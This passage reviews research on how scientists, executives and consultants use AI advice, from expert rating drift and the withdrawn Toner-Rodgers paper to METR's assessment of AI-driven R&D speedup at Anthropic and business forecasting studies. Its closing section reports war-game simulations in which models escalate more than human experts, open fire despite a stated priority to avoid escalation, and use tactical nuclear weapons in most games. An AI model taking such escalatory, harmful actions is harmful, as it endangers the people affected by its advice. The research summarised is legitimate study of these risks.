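### Experts who change their minds

Checking whether a researcher was right to accept a suggestion requires someone, usually an expert, to judge the result. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts' judgments stay consistent over time. They asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI. The seventh was a human idea from a recent paper and was the same in both rounds, which the participants did not know in advance. Participants scored every idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on eight specific qualities, which gave 7,938 ratings.

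The overall scores for the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. About 59% of the variation reflected lasting differences between ideas and raters, and the rest was inconsistency. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. Originality ratings were about as reliable as the overall scores, but clarity ratings were much less reliable, at 0.28. If the inconsistency is random, averaging two ratings that the same person gives weeks apart would raise the reliability of the overall score to about 0.74, so a biologist choosing between promising hypotheses may benefit from scoring them again a month later.

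The evidence that standards move in some direction is weak, although the study's title suggests that they do. The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, which could be chance. The relative importance that researchers gave to different qualities did not change detectably either. They apparently kept valuing the same qualities but were unsure how much of each an idea had.

Even random inconsistency in ratings can mislead a developer. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an LLM judge to match the first set of ratings, then used it to pick the AI ideas for the second round from the same pool. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which many studies would report as progress. But the repeated human idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round, although it hadn't changed. Subtracting each person's change on that idea turned the gain into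 a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. This correction relies on a single noisy rating per person, so it can't rule out a modest improvement. The result still shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can produce a false improvement, and repeating one idea in a survey is a simple way to detect the problem.

### Junior and senior researchers

Less experienced researchers may respond more to AI advice. In the preprint experiment by Wang and colleagues, the emailed feedback raised revisions by 18.9% among authors early in their careers and by 20.2% among those with fewer influential papers, while the effects for more established authors were small and could have been zero. (A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another is not enough to establish that the groups differ, so this is weaker support than it seems.)

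A higher adoption rate among novices could mean that they over-rely on AI, that senior researchers under-rely on it, or both. Adoption rates alone don't show which. Suppose a junior and a senior researcher each receive ten suggestions, four of which would improve their project. If the junior adopts seven, including all four good ones, and the senior adopts only two good ones, the junior has over-relied three times and the senior has under-relied twice. The same rates could also be appropriate. If the junior's project is weaker to begin with, seven of the suggestions might improve it, while only two would improve the senior's.

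Novices seem most likely to over-rely on AI when judging whether an idea is new. They have read fewer papers, so they are less likely to recognise an old method in new wording. Even Gupta and Pruthi's experts found the copied methods in AI proposals only after searching for them. A junior researcher's impression that an AI-assisted idea is new is therefore weak evidence of its novelty.

The case that senior researchers rely too little on AI rests partly on Bao and colleagues' survey, in which highly cited scientists rated AI hypotheses no lower than others did but were less willing to pursue them. Experienced researchers aren't always reluctant, though. The chemists who tested HALO had worked in the field for a decade on average, and they used the AI heavily until they had an idea of their own. A study's conclusion about their reliance would therefore have depended on whether it measured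 the first ten minutes or the last ten.

The preprint experiment fits the third possibility, that the suggestions are more useful to some people than to others. The feedback had clear effects on early-career authors, on authors outside English-speaking countries (19.9% more revisions) and on papers that cited relatively little earlier work (26.4% more). Wang and colleagues suggest that these authors have less access to criticism from peers. A professor who has already presented a paper at four seminars may ignore an AI's comments because someone at a seminar has already made them.

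Low adoption doesn't prove that senior researchers are unaffected by AI suggestions. A commentary in The Transmitter argues that expertise does little to help people notice when something has changed how they frame a problem. It cites German legal professionals whose sentences shifted towards the number they had just rolled on loaded dice, and skilled readers of mammograms who missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer assistance. None of these people were scientists reading an LLM's hypotheses. But suggestions could narrow a senior researcher's thinking even if the researcher rejected all of them, and an experiment that counts only adopted suggestions would miss that influence.

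Seniority may also be a poor measure of judgement. In the student experiment, undergraduates' proposals ranked above graduate students' on the same questions, although the groups differed in other ways, possibly including language background. Among the Duke researchers, professors scored the repeated idea no differently from junior colleagues, but the analysis did not test whether professors were more consistent.

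An experiment could distinguish between these interpretations if it recorded each researcher's first idea, the AI's suggestion and the final idea, and had several experts score all three without knowing which was which. The experimenters could then count how often juniors and seniors accept suggestions that are better or worse than their own ideas. The experts would need to score everything at least twice. Because scores for untested ideas are also poor predictors of how those ideas turn out, the best place to start would be a field like prompting research, where someone could carry out the ideas in a couple of weeks.

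## What publication records and research organisations show

Most experiments on how researchers use AI last a few weeks. Publication records cover decades and millions of papers, so they can show whether scientists who use AI publish more than others or study different topics. They can't by themselves show that AI caused any difference, because scientists choose whether to use it, and those who do may also have more money, data or ambition.

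### Finding AI use in published papers

Databases of papers don't record whether the authors used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They then ran it on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and it flagged 310,957 of them (0.75%). *Nature* has since accepted the study.

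To check BERT's accuracy, three experts labelled each of 1,320 papers without seeing its answers. BERT's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged nothing else. That is good, but the sample is small for such a rare category. If BERT wrongly flagged just 0.2% of ordinary papers, about 82,000 of the papers it counted as AI papers, roughly a quarter, would be errors, yet a sample of 1,320 would contain only two or three of them.

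The study's definition of AI use also differs considerably from getting advice from AI. The most common methods in the flagged papers include principal component analysis, a way of simplifying data that is far older than chatbots, and neural networks that recognise images. LLMs are among the common methods only in the last few years of the data. A biologist who analysed microscope images with a neural network in 2018 counts as an AI user, but one who got a hypothesis from ChatGPT in 2025 and didn't mention it in the abstract does not. The results therefore mostly concern AI as a tool for analysing data.

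### More papers on a narrower range of topics

According to Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

Some of the gap in output may come from how the researchers identified AI users. They counted scientists as AI users only if they had published at least one AI paper, and scientists who write more papers have more chances to produce one. If AI had no effect on output and every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of being counted as an AI user, compared with 2% for a scientist with three.

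Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and AI users still did better. That makes it less likely that the whole advantage comes from better scientists choosing AI. But journals and funders may favour AI work. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine in *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) that research using AI is easier to fund and publish. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish that AI use causes the advantage.

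They measured the range of topics by converting papers into numbers, as Bao and colleagues did with hypotheses, and comparing how wide an area batches of AI papers and other papers covered. The AI batches typically covered 4.63% less. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The study's comparison of two sets of papers doesn't fully support the claim in its abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. Adding AI papers to the literature can narrow its range of topics only if they replace papers that scientists would have written about something else. This is plausible because scientists have limited time, but the comparison doesn't measure it. AI papers also share a technical vocabulary, which may make them look more alike than their subjects are. Bao and colleagues' analysis of nearly 39 million papers also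 found some signs of narrowing, but it relied mainly on timing.

The availability of data was the best explanation Hao and colleagues found for the concentration. Scientists adopted AI most where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. AlphaFold shows how much data a success can require. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that it learned from decades of experiments on protein structure that had cost about $20 billion. A biologist who has an important question but data from only forty patients can't use AI in the same way, and may be tempted to choose a question with more data.

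Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds" and suspect that they duplicate work. However, the papers citing an individual AI paper covered a slightly wider area (3.46%) than those citing a non-AI paper.

AI papers also had fewer junior authors, averaging 1.99 compared with 2.89 for other papers. This may only reflect how computational research works, but if AI is replacing junior scientists, fewer people will get the practice they need to judge hypotheses later.

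### Why another study found more novelty

In *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, a 2024 draft, Chen, Ho and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that AI papers tend to be more novel than others. They sorted 93 million papers from 2000 to 2021 into AI and non-AI papers by searching for 25 common AI terms, and scored each paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of references was compared with chance. At the middle of the range, AI papers scored 0.69 standard deviations higher than other papers, and among the most novel tenth the gap was 0.76.

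They also measured disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The typical AI paper scored 0.40 standard deviations higher, but the most disruptive AI papers had no such advantage. A version of their paper revised in April 2026, cited in the student-team study by Chen and colleagues, still links AI use to higher novelty and disruption on average.

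The findings about narrowing and novelty can both be true. Suppose a hundred biologists each train the same kind of neural network on the same protein database. Each paper will score well for novelty because it cites both biology and computer science, at least until that combination becomes common, but together the papers will cover a very narrow range of topics.

The novelty score may also reflect the method more than the idea. A biologist who uses a neural network has to cite work on neural networks, so the paper will have unusual references even if its hypothesis is ordinary. Chen, Ho and colleagues found that AI papers cited 53% more work from other fields, but these citations were concentrated in a few fields, which lowered novelty. AI papers also cited 102% more work from their own field, which also lowered novelty.

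The choice of fields probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of applying it, while Chen, Ho and colleagues included all 19 fields in their database. But the gains in novelty and disruption were largest in basic science, where the two studies overlap most, and smallest or negative in the humanities.

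A more recent study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), found that AI papers scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations, though the results depended heavily on how scientists used AI. Papers that adapted it to the problems of a field did especially well on citations and on one of the novelty measures. According to the study, publication records can't reliably show some other uses, such as those that affect productivity and writing style. Asking a chatbot which hypothesis to test is probably just as hard to detect from these records.

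### The Toner-Rodgers paper

An experiment inside a research organisation could show whether AI improves research, and for about six months many readers believed one had been done. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool that designs new materials. Toner-Rodgers claimed that a large US firm had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves, with teams randomly assigned to each wave.

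By his account, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could pick out the AI's good suggestions, while the bottom third gained little. He also claimed the new materials were more novel than existing ones, which would have been strong evidence against narrowing.

The paper includes thanks to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, for their guidance, and to audiences at MIT and the National Bureau of Economic Research for their comments. On 30 April 2025, Quanta Magazine called the results "striking". A protein engineer told the magazine that the results reminded him of earlier debates in his own field, and Listgarten suggested a reason for another of the paper's claims, that the firm's scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

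Sixteen days later, MIT announced that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Quanta Magazine left its article online but added asterisks in six places to mark passages that relied on the paper. None of the paper's figures can be used as evidence for or against AI, and whether such a tool helps materials scientists remains an open question.

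The paper was easy to believe partly because it fit the theory that extra ideas help most when people can rank them well. Readers who knew that theory would have expected experts to gain more than novices. The result was also welcome to anyone who hoped that AI would speed up research without making expertise obsolete. And it offered what Toner-Rodgers described as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development. But he didn't name the firm, so outsiders couldn't easily confirm that the experiment had taken place. Someone independent should have done so before anyone discussed what the results meant.

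### What AI developers report about their own research

AI companies are research organisations too, and they use their own models heavily. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures so that the public can follow what happens inside AI companies. It also proposes measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

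Claude did this work under human supervision, and the 26% estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, and some caution is reasonable. In the student-team experiment, GPT-4.1 scored AI-assisted proposals higher even though human reviewers saw no difference, and Anthropic's models might similarly overrate Claude's contribution. But the increase is more convincing than the level, because a constant bias could hardly turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

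AI's share of the work also depends on how one measures it. If a researcher spends an afternoon deciding to study one training method instead of another, and AI agents then spend 300 hours running the experiments, AI has done nearly all the work by hours, though the researcher's decision may have mattered more than anything that followed.

Asking employees how much AI helps them is no more reliable. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

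METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

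The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Even so, METR had far more access than any reader of a company announcement, and this is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up research at an AI company. The finding may not carry over to biology, where an experiment can't run entirely on a computer.

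### Leading research and choosing questions

A model can take a project from plan to result once someone else has decided the project is worth doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, so the research question has already been chosen. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve fifteen months later.

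An internal Anthropic test came closer to measuring research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes it as a comparison of Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude had become the better researcher, because the sessions, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, came from just before a researcher took a wrong turn.

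That selection makes the score hard to interpret. If a researcher makes 100 decisions and ten are wrong turns, a model with a score of 64% would improve about six of them. If it also made ten of the other 90 decisions worse, the researcher would do worse overall by always following it. If the researcher can tell when a project is about to go wrong, the test shows that Claude can be a useful second opinion at that point.

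BeInCrypto also reports Anthropic's caution that Claude had not yet shown the research taste to choose which problems matter most. Later models may be better at this, but it will be hard to tell, because a company can see whether a project reached its goal but not what the projects it turned down would have achieved. José Penadés, whose laboratory tested Google's Co-Scientist, told Quanta Magazine that asking the question is "the most valuable thing" and that he didn't know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

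In 2024 the physicist Mario Krenn, who then ran a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, trained an AI on millions of papers and had it suggest research ideas tailored to individual scientists. More than 100 of the scientists rated how interesting the ideas were. Most ideas got the lowest score, 1 out of 5, but about a quarter got a 4 or 5. Krenn thought that was a good start, and said he wasn't sure he could come up with so many interesting ideas himself. Bastos declined to take part, replying that she did not see how producing research ideas faster would solve the problems science faces.

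## Experiments with executives, consultants and entrepreneurs

Most experiments with leaders use small questions that can be answered within hours or weeks, because companies are unlikely to let researchers decide at random whether they follow a chatbot's advice on an acquisition. In other experiments, a model takes the leader's place in a simulation.

### A forecast of one share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price. Each person privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups without AI and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

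In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion groups became less likely to.

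The finding about optimism is based on about 300 people, but the finding about accuracy depends on a single share price. Suppose an executive first forecasts $140 and raises this to $145 after reading ChatGPT's answer. If the share ends the month at $130, the advice has increased the error from $10 to $15. If it ends at $150, the advice has halved the error. Because everyone was forecasting the same price, the group that happened to move in the right direction would look wiser, even with another thousand executives. Having them forecast ten different shares over several months would have been a much better test.

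The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without advice, so some of the $5.11 may have come from looking longer at a rising chart. Random assignment does support the $7.31 difference between the two groups. But the discussion groups had an advantage over executives working alone with a chatbot that has little to do with human wisdom. When several people with different forecasts all move towards their average, their typical error falls or stays the same, whatever the price does.

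The decimals are doubtful evidence too. Someone who copies "$142.37" from a screen may be no more certain than someone who writes "$140".

The experiment covered only one share over one month, but other research makes its result more believable. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models put too much weight on recent performance when they forecast short-term returns, although share prices tend to reverse slightly over such periods. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic compared with both past and later returns. One would therefore expect ChatGPT's advice on a steeply rising share like Nvidia's to be too hopeful in most months, not only in the month of the experiment.

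Warning the model about this bias has a limited effect. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Clifton Green, one of the researchers, reports that better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly, even though the models could explain the relevant ideas from behavioural finance.

The ChatGPT version in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, a problem that newer assistants with web search can avoid. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested four newer systems and still found recurring errors, including financial misconceptions, outdated or invented information, and mistakes carried over from one step to the next. With suitable guidance and supervision, the models could outperform the market. This is encouraging for a financial analyst, but an executive asking a quick question between meetings may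 not recognise a financial misconception.

### Forecasts that AI improved

AI advice has done much better on other kinds of forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult throughout. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to advise like a superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events usually happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

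Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. The similarity is surprising because one assistant was deliberately bad. Its forecasts may still have been better than most people's, or people may have discounted its overconfidence. Experiments that plant specific errors in the advice test more directly whether people notice them. One of the six questions had an outsized influence on the result. In an exploratory analysis without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

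The control group also had an AI, so these figures compare better assistants with a worse one and don't show how people would have done alone. Six questions are a better test than one share price, but they are still few.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can pick promising businesses. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde chose 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the outcome. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, and predicted each time which project would raise more money. The researchers then ranked the projects by each model's answers and compared the rankings with those of 346 managers and three investors.

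The ranking by the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. The model picked the winner in nearly four out of five pairs, while the best human did so in about three out of five, according to Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*. With only 30 projects, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.9. Picking the best of many models after the results are known also slightly overstates how good that model is. But several of the top models beat the managers by a large margin.

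Combining human and AI judgments gave worse results than the AI alone, which the researchers call the "Augmentation Trap". The theory of advice predicts this when one forecaster is much weaker than the other and adds mostly noise. The managers served as a benchmark, so the judgments seem to have been combined with a formula. A manager who read a model's reasons before choosing might have used its advice more selectively.

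The amount a project raises on Kickstarter is also a narrow measure of a good business. Backers decide largely from the project's page, a kind of text that language models handle well. Whether the company delivers its product and survives for five years depends on much that isn't on the page. A model that predicts funding well may be predicting what backers like, much as the models that ranked drug targets were predicting which targets companies would choose to test.

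The Nvidia result is compatible with these successes. A share price already reflects what thousands of investors have read, so a model drawing on the same material has little to add, and its tendency to extrapolate can do harm. The Kickstarter projects had no such price. An executive who wants a forecast could start by checking whether a market price already provides one. Most questions about an acquisition, such as whether the engineers will stay, have no market price, like the Kickstarter projects. But acquisition questions are also much rarer, and no model has a track record on them.

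### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The best-known experiment on AI and business advice took place in 2023 and used GPT-4, a model that is now outdated. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) studied 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Some were given GPT-4, others were given GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it, and a control group had no AI. Strong performance could count towards the consultants' bonuses.

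About half the consultants were asked to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They were given 18 tasks, from listing ideas to writing a press release. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. The control group averaged 4.38, the GPT-4 group 5.68 and the trained group 5.86. The consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Those who had done worst on an earlier task without AI improved the most.

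The size of the gain in creativity depends on who judges it. Students of product and industrial design with footwear experience scored the shoe ideas one at a time, ignoring the quality of the writing, and rated those from the AI groups 12% to 14% more creative. This is a clear improvement, but less than half the 30% to 34% gain in the main scores. The same students found larger gains when they graded all 18 tasks, so the smaller figure is specific to the raw ideas.

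The other half of the consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case to make sure someone who simply pasted everything into GPT-4 would get a wrong recommendation.

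| Group | Right recommendation | Coherence (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

BCG consultants and business students gave the coherence scores without knowing the right answer, judging only how clear and persuasive each argument was. AI raised these scores even for wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations written with AI averaged about 7, while right ones written without it averaged about 6. A chief executive choosing between two such recommendations by the quality of the argument would probably have chosen the wrong one.

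Because the researchers designed the case to mislead GPT-4, it shows how much harm a wrong answer from the model can do, but not how often a consultant would meet one. This design puts p, the AI's accuracy in the formula for a person who takes advice, close to zero. The final score is then the consultant's own accuracy, 0.845, multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the chance of giving up a right answer for wrong advice. The results correspond to a b of about 16% without training and 29% with it. These estimates are rough because the consultants had the AI from the start and some may have guided it to the right answer. Still, 16% is close to the roughly 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Most of the consultants resisted the bad advice, even though it came from a tool that their employer had supplied for the purpose.

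The evidence on training is weaker. The trained group did significantly worse than the control group, but the 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could explain it. The training consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively, and it slightly improved the shoe plans. On the brand case, the trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than the untrained ones. They may have become better at getting a polished answer and so felt less need to read the interviews, but the experiment can't confirm that. These results give no reason to think that training people to find a model's errors would backfire.

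Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides. Planning a shoe launch and choosing a brand are both ordinary work for a BCG consultant, and the consultants could not tell from the second task that GPT-4 would fail at it.

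The idea of a frontier is more useful for alerting people that AI can harm their work on some tasks than for identifying those tasks. The researchers tested GPT-4 on each task to find out which side of the frontier it was on, but a consultant with a new client can't do that without already knowing the answer to the client's problem. The study also contains only one task outside the frontier, so it can't show what such tasks have in common or how much AI would harm the work on a typical one.

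Newer models move the frontier, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected, so a task that was outside it may now be inside. The brand case very likely is already. It required combining a spreadsheet with a few interviews, far less material than Kosmos handled in a single run in 2025. Consultants who used a current model on the same case would probably do better than those without one.

Such progress also makes people's experience outdated. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust AI with this kind of case would now rely on it too little. Relying on it too much is probably more dangerous, because a consultant who has seen a model solve fifty cases in a row will read the interviews less carefully on the fifty-first. The remaining failures may also be concentrated in open-ended work such as choosing a strategy, where nobody can check the answer quickly.

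The participants were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. A partner with twenty years of experience might have noticed the crucial detail in the interviews immediately, or might have asked a junior colleague to read them, who would then have used a chatbot.

### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half of them could use WhatsApp to message GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business mentor. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits, which makes this one of the very few experiments to measure whether AI advice improved real businesses.

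The researchers could not detect an average effect, but the effect appeared to differ between owners. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were equally large, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial of this size would be very unlikely to detect in the sales of small shops and workshops.

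The gain for strong performers is less certain than the loss for weak performers or the difference in the assistant's effect on the two groups. Weak performers with the assistant did worse than similar owners who had only the guide. Owners were randomly assigned before anyone used the assistant, so the tendency of weak businesses to keep struggling doesn't alone explain the losses.

Strong and weak performers differed in which advice they put into practice, although they seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice. Suppose the assistant tells two shopkeepers to cut prices, advertise and add a new product. The one who knows that the shop's margins are already thin will skip the price cut and try the advertising. The other may do all three and lose money on every sale. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account of the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review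 Middle East, identifies the owner's judgement as the key factor in whether the advice helped.

At BCG, by contrast, the weaker half gained most from AI on the shoe tasks. This may be partly because even BCG's weaker consultants are highly selected. The tasks also differ. A press release drafted by GPT-4 is nearly finished, so a poor writer who submits it improves a lot, but the value of a list of suggestions for a shop depends on how well the shopkeeper chooses among them. The biologist faces the same problem, but the shopkeeper risks household income on each idea tested.

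A chief executive resembles the shopkeeper more than the writer of the press release. But the Kenyan owners could reverse most of their choices within weeks and see the effect on sales, and they had no colleagues whose job was to object. Larger companies have finance departments that might catch a bad price cut, though they also make decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Simulated companies and boards

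In the remaining experiments, models made decisions or played the role of decision-makers. They give some idea of what a model would recommend, but they can't show what a leader would do with the recommendation.

Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, run a virtual car company. The simulation imitated the US car industry, including shocks such as Covid-19, and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions per round. The aim was to raise the company's market value without getting fired by a virtual board. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, 344 people played the same game for comparison, including students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank.

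GPT-4o was better at designing products and controlling costs, but it failed when the market changed unexpectedly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI* attributes this to a reliance on what worked in the past and contrasts the model with human executives, who build in flexibility. The managers in the experiment were bankers running an imaginary car company, so the result is poor evidence of what experienced car executives would do, though it is better evidence about the model. GPT-4o optimised for steady conditions and did badly in a shock, which resembles the extrapolation in the share forecasts. An executive might ask any model for a version of its plan that assumes sales fall by a third.

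In a later simulation, described in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents. Independent experts and AI assessors judged the meetings on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, directors' participation and the chair's performance.

The AI board did better than the human one on almost everything. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports the assessors' complaints that the human directors "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the documents they had received. The AI board cited figures, resolved discrepancies between them and ended with clear next steps. The assessors found it weaker on the informal and personal side of governance; INSEAD's summary of the research mentions trust-building and empathy.

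None of the eight criteria measures whether the decision was right, because a simulated case has no later results. The assessors judged how well each board argued and organised itself, but at BCG the groups with the most coherent arguments made the worst recommendations. Some of the criteria also favour software, because agents that follow a standard board procedure will all speak in turn and will all have read the papers. With only one AI board, there is no way to tell how much the results would vary if the same agents ran again.

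The criticism of the human boards is still useful, because directors who haven't read the papers can't catch errors in them, whoever wrote them. Shekshnia suggests that AI could summarise the papers for directors, work out alternatives that management omitted, or point out when a good comment has been forgotten. Yakubovich warns that a mistake by an AI can escalate quickly and that companies have to decide where people should be ready to catch it.

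Researchers have also tried AI in real executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. According to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*, the AI enriched the discussion by encouraging the executives to consider alternatives. One company's meetings can't show whether its decisions improved, but in this use the model suggests options and people who know the company choose among them.

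### Simulated security crises

Governments have an even stronger reason to test advice in simulations, since they can't experiment with real wars. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The teams advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models received the same briefing and simulated a whole team's discussion and choices.

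GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts better. The models sometimes behaved more aggressively than the experts. For example, after a restrained first move, the human teams became aggressive in the second move 65% of the time and GPT-4o 86%. When the researchers added the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to open fire on Chinese vessels.

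The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to argue until they reached agreement. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A minister who asked one of these models to imagine how a cautious general and a hawkish one would see a plan would therefore learn very little, though the dialogue might read well.

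The models' differences from the experts aren't necessarily errors. The researchers designed the crisis to have no best action, and experts might be wrong in a real crisis. The researchers also told the models to imitate a human team, so the experiment tested them as stand-ins for people in war games more than as advisers. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold less farcical discussions, and the quality of the discussions had already improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

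Newer models reason for much longer, but that has not made them restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

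Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation replaced its already very aggressive choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

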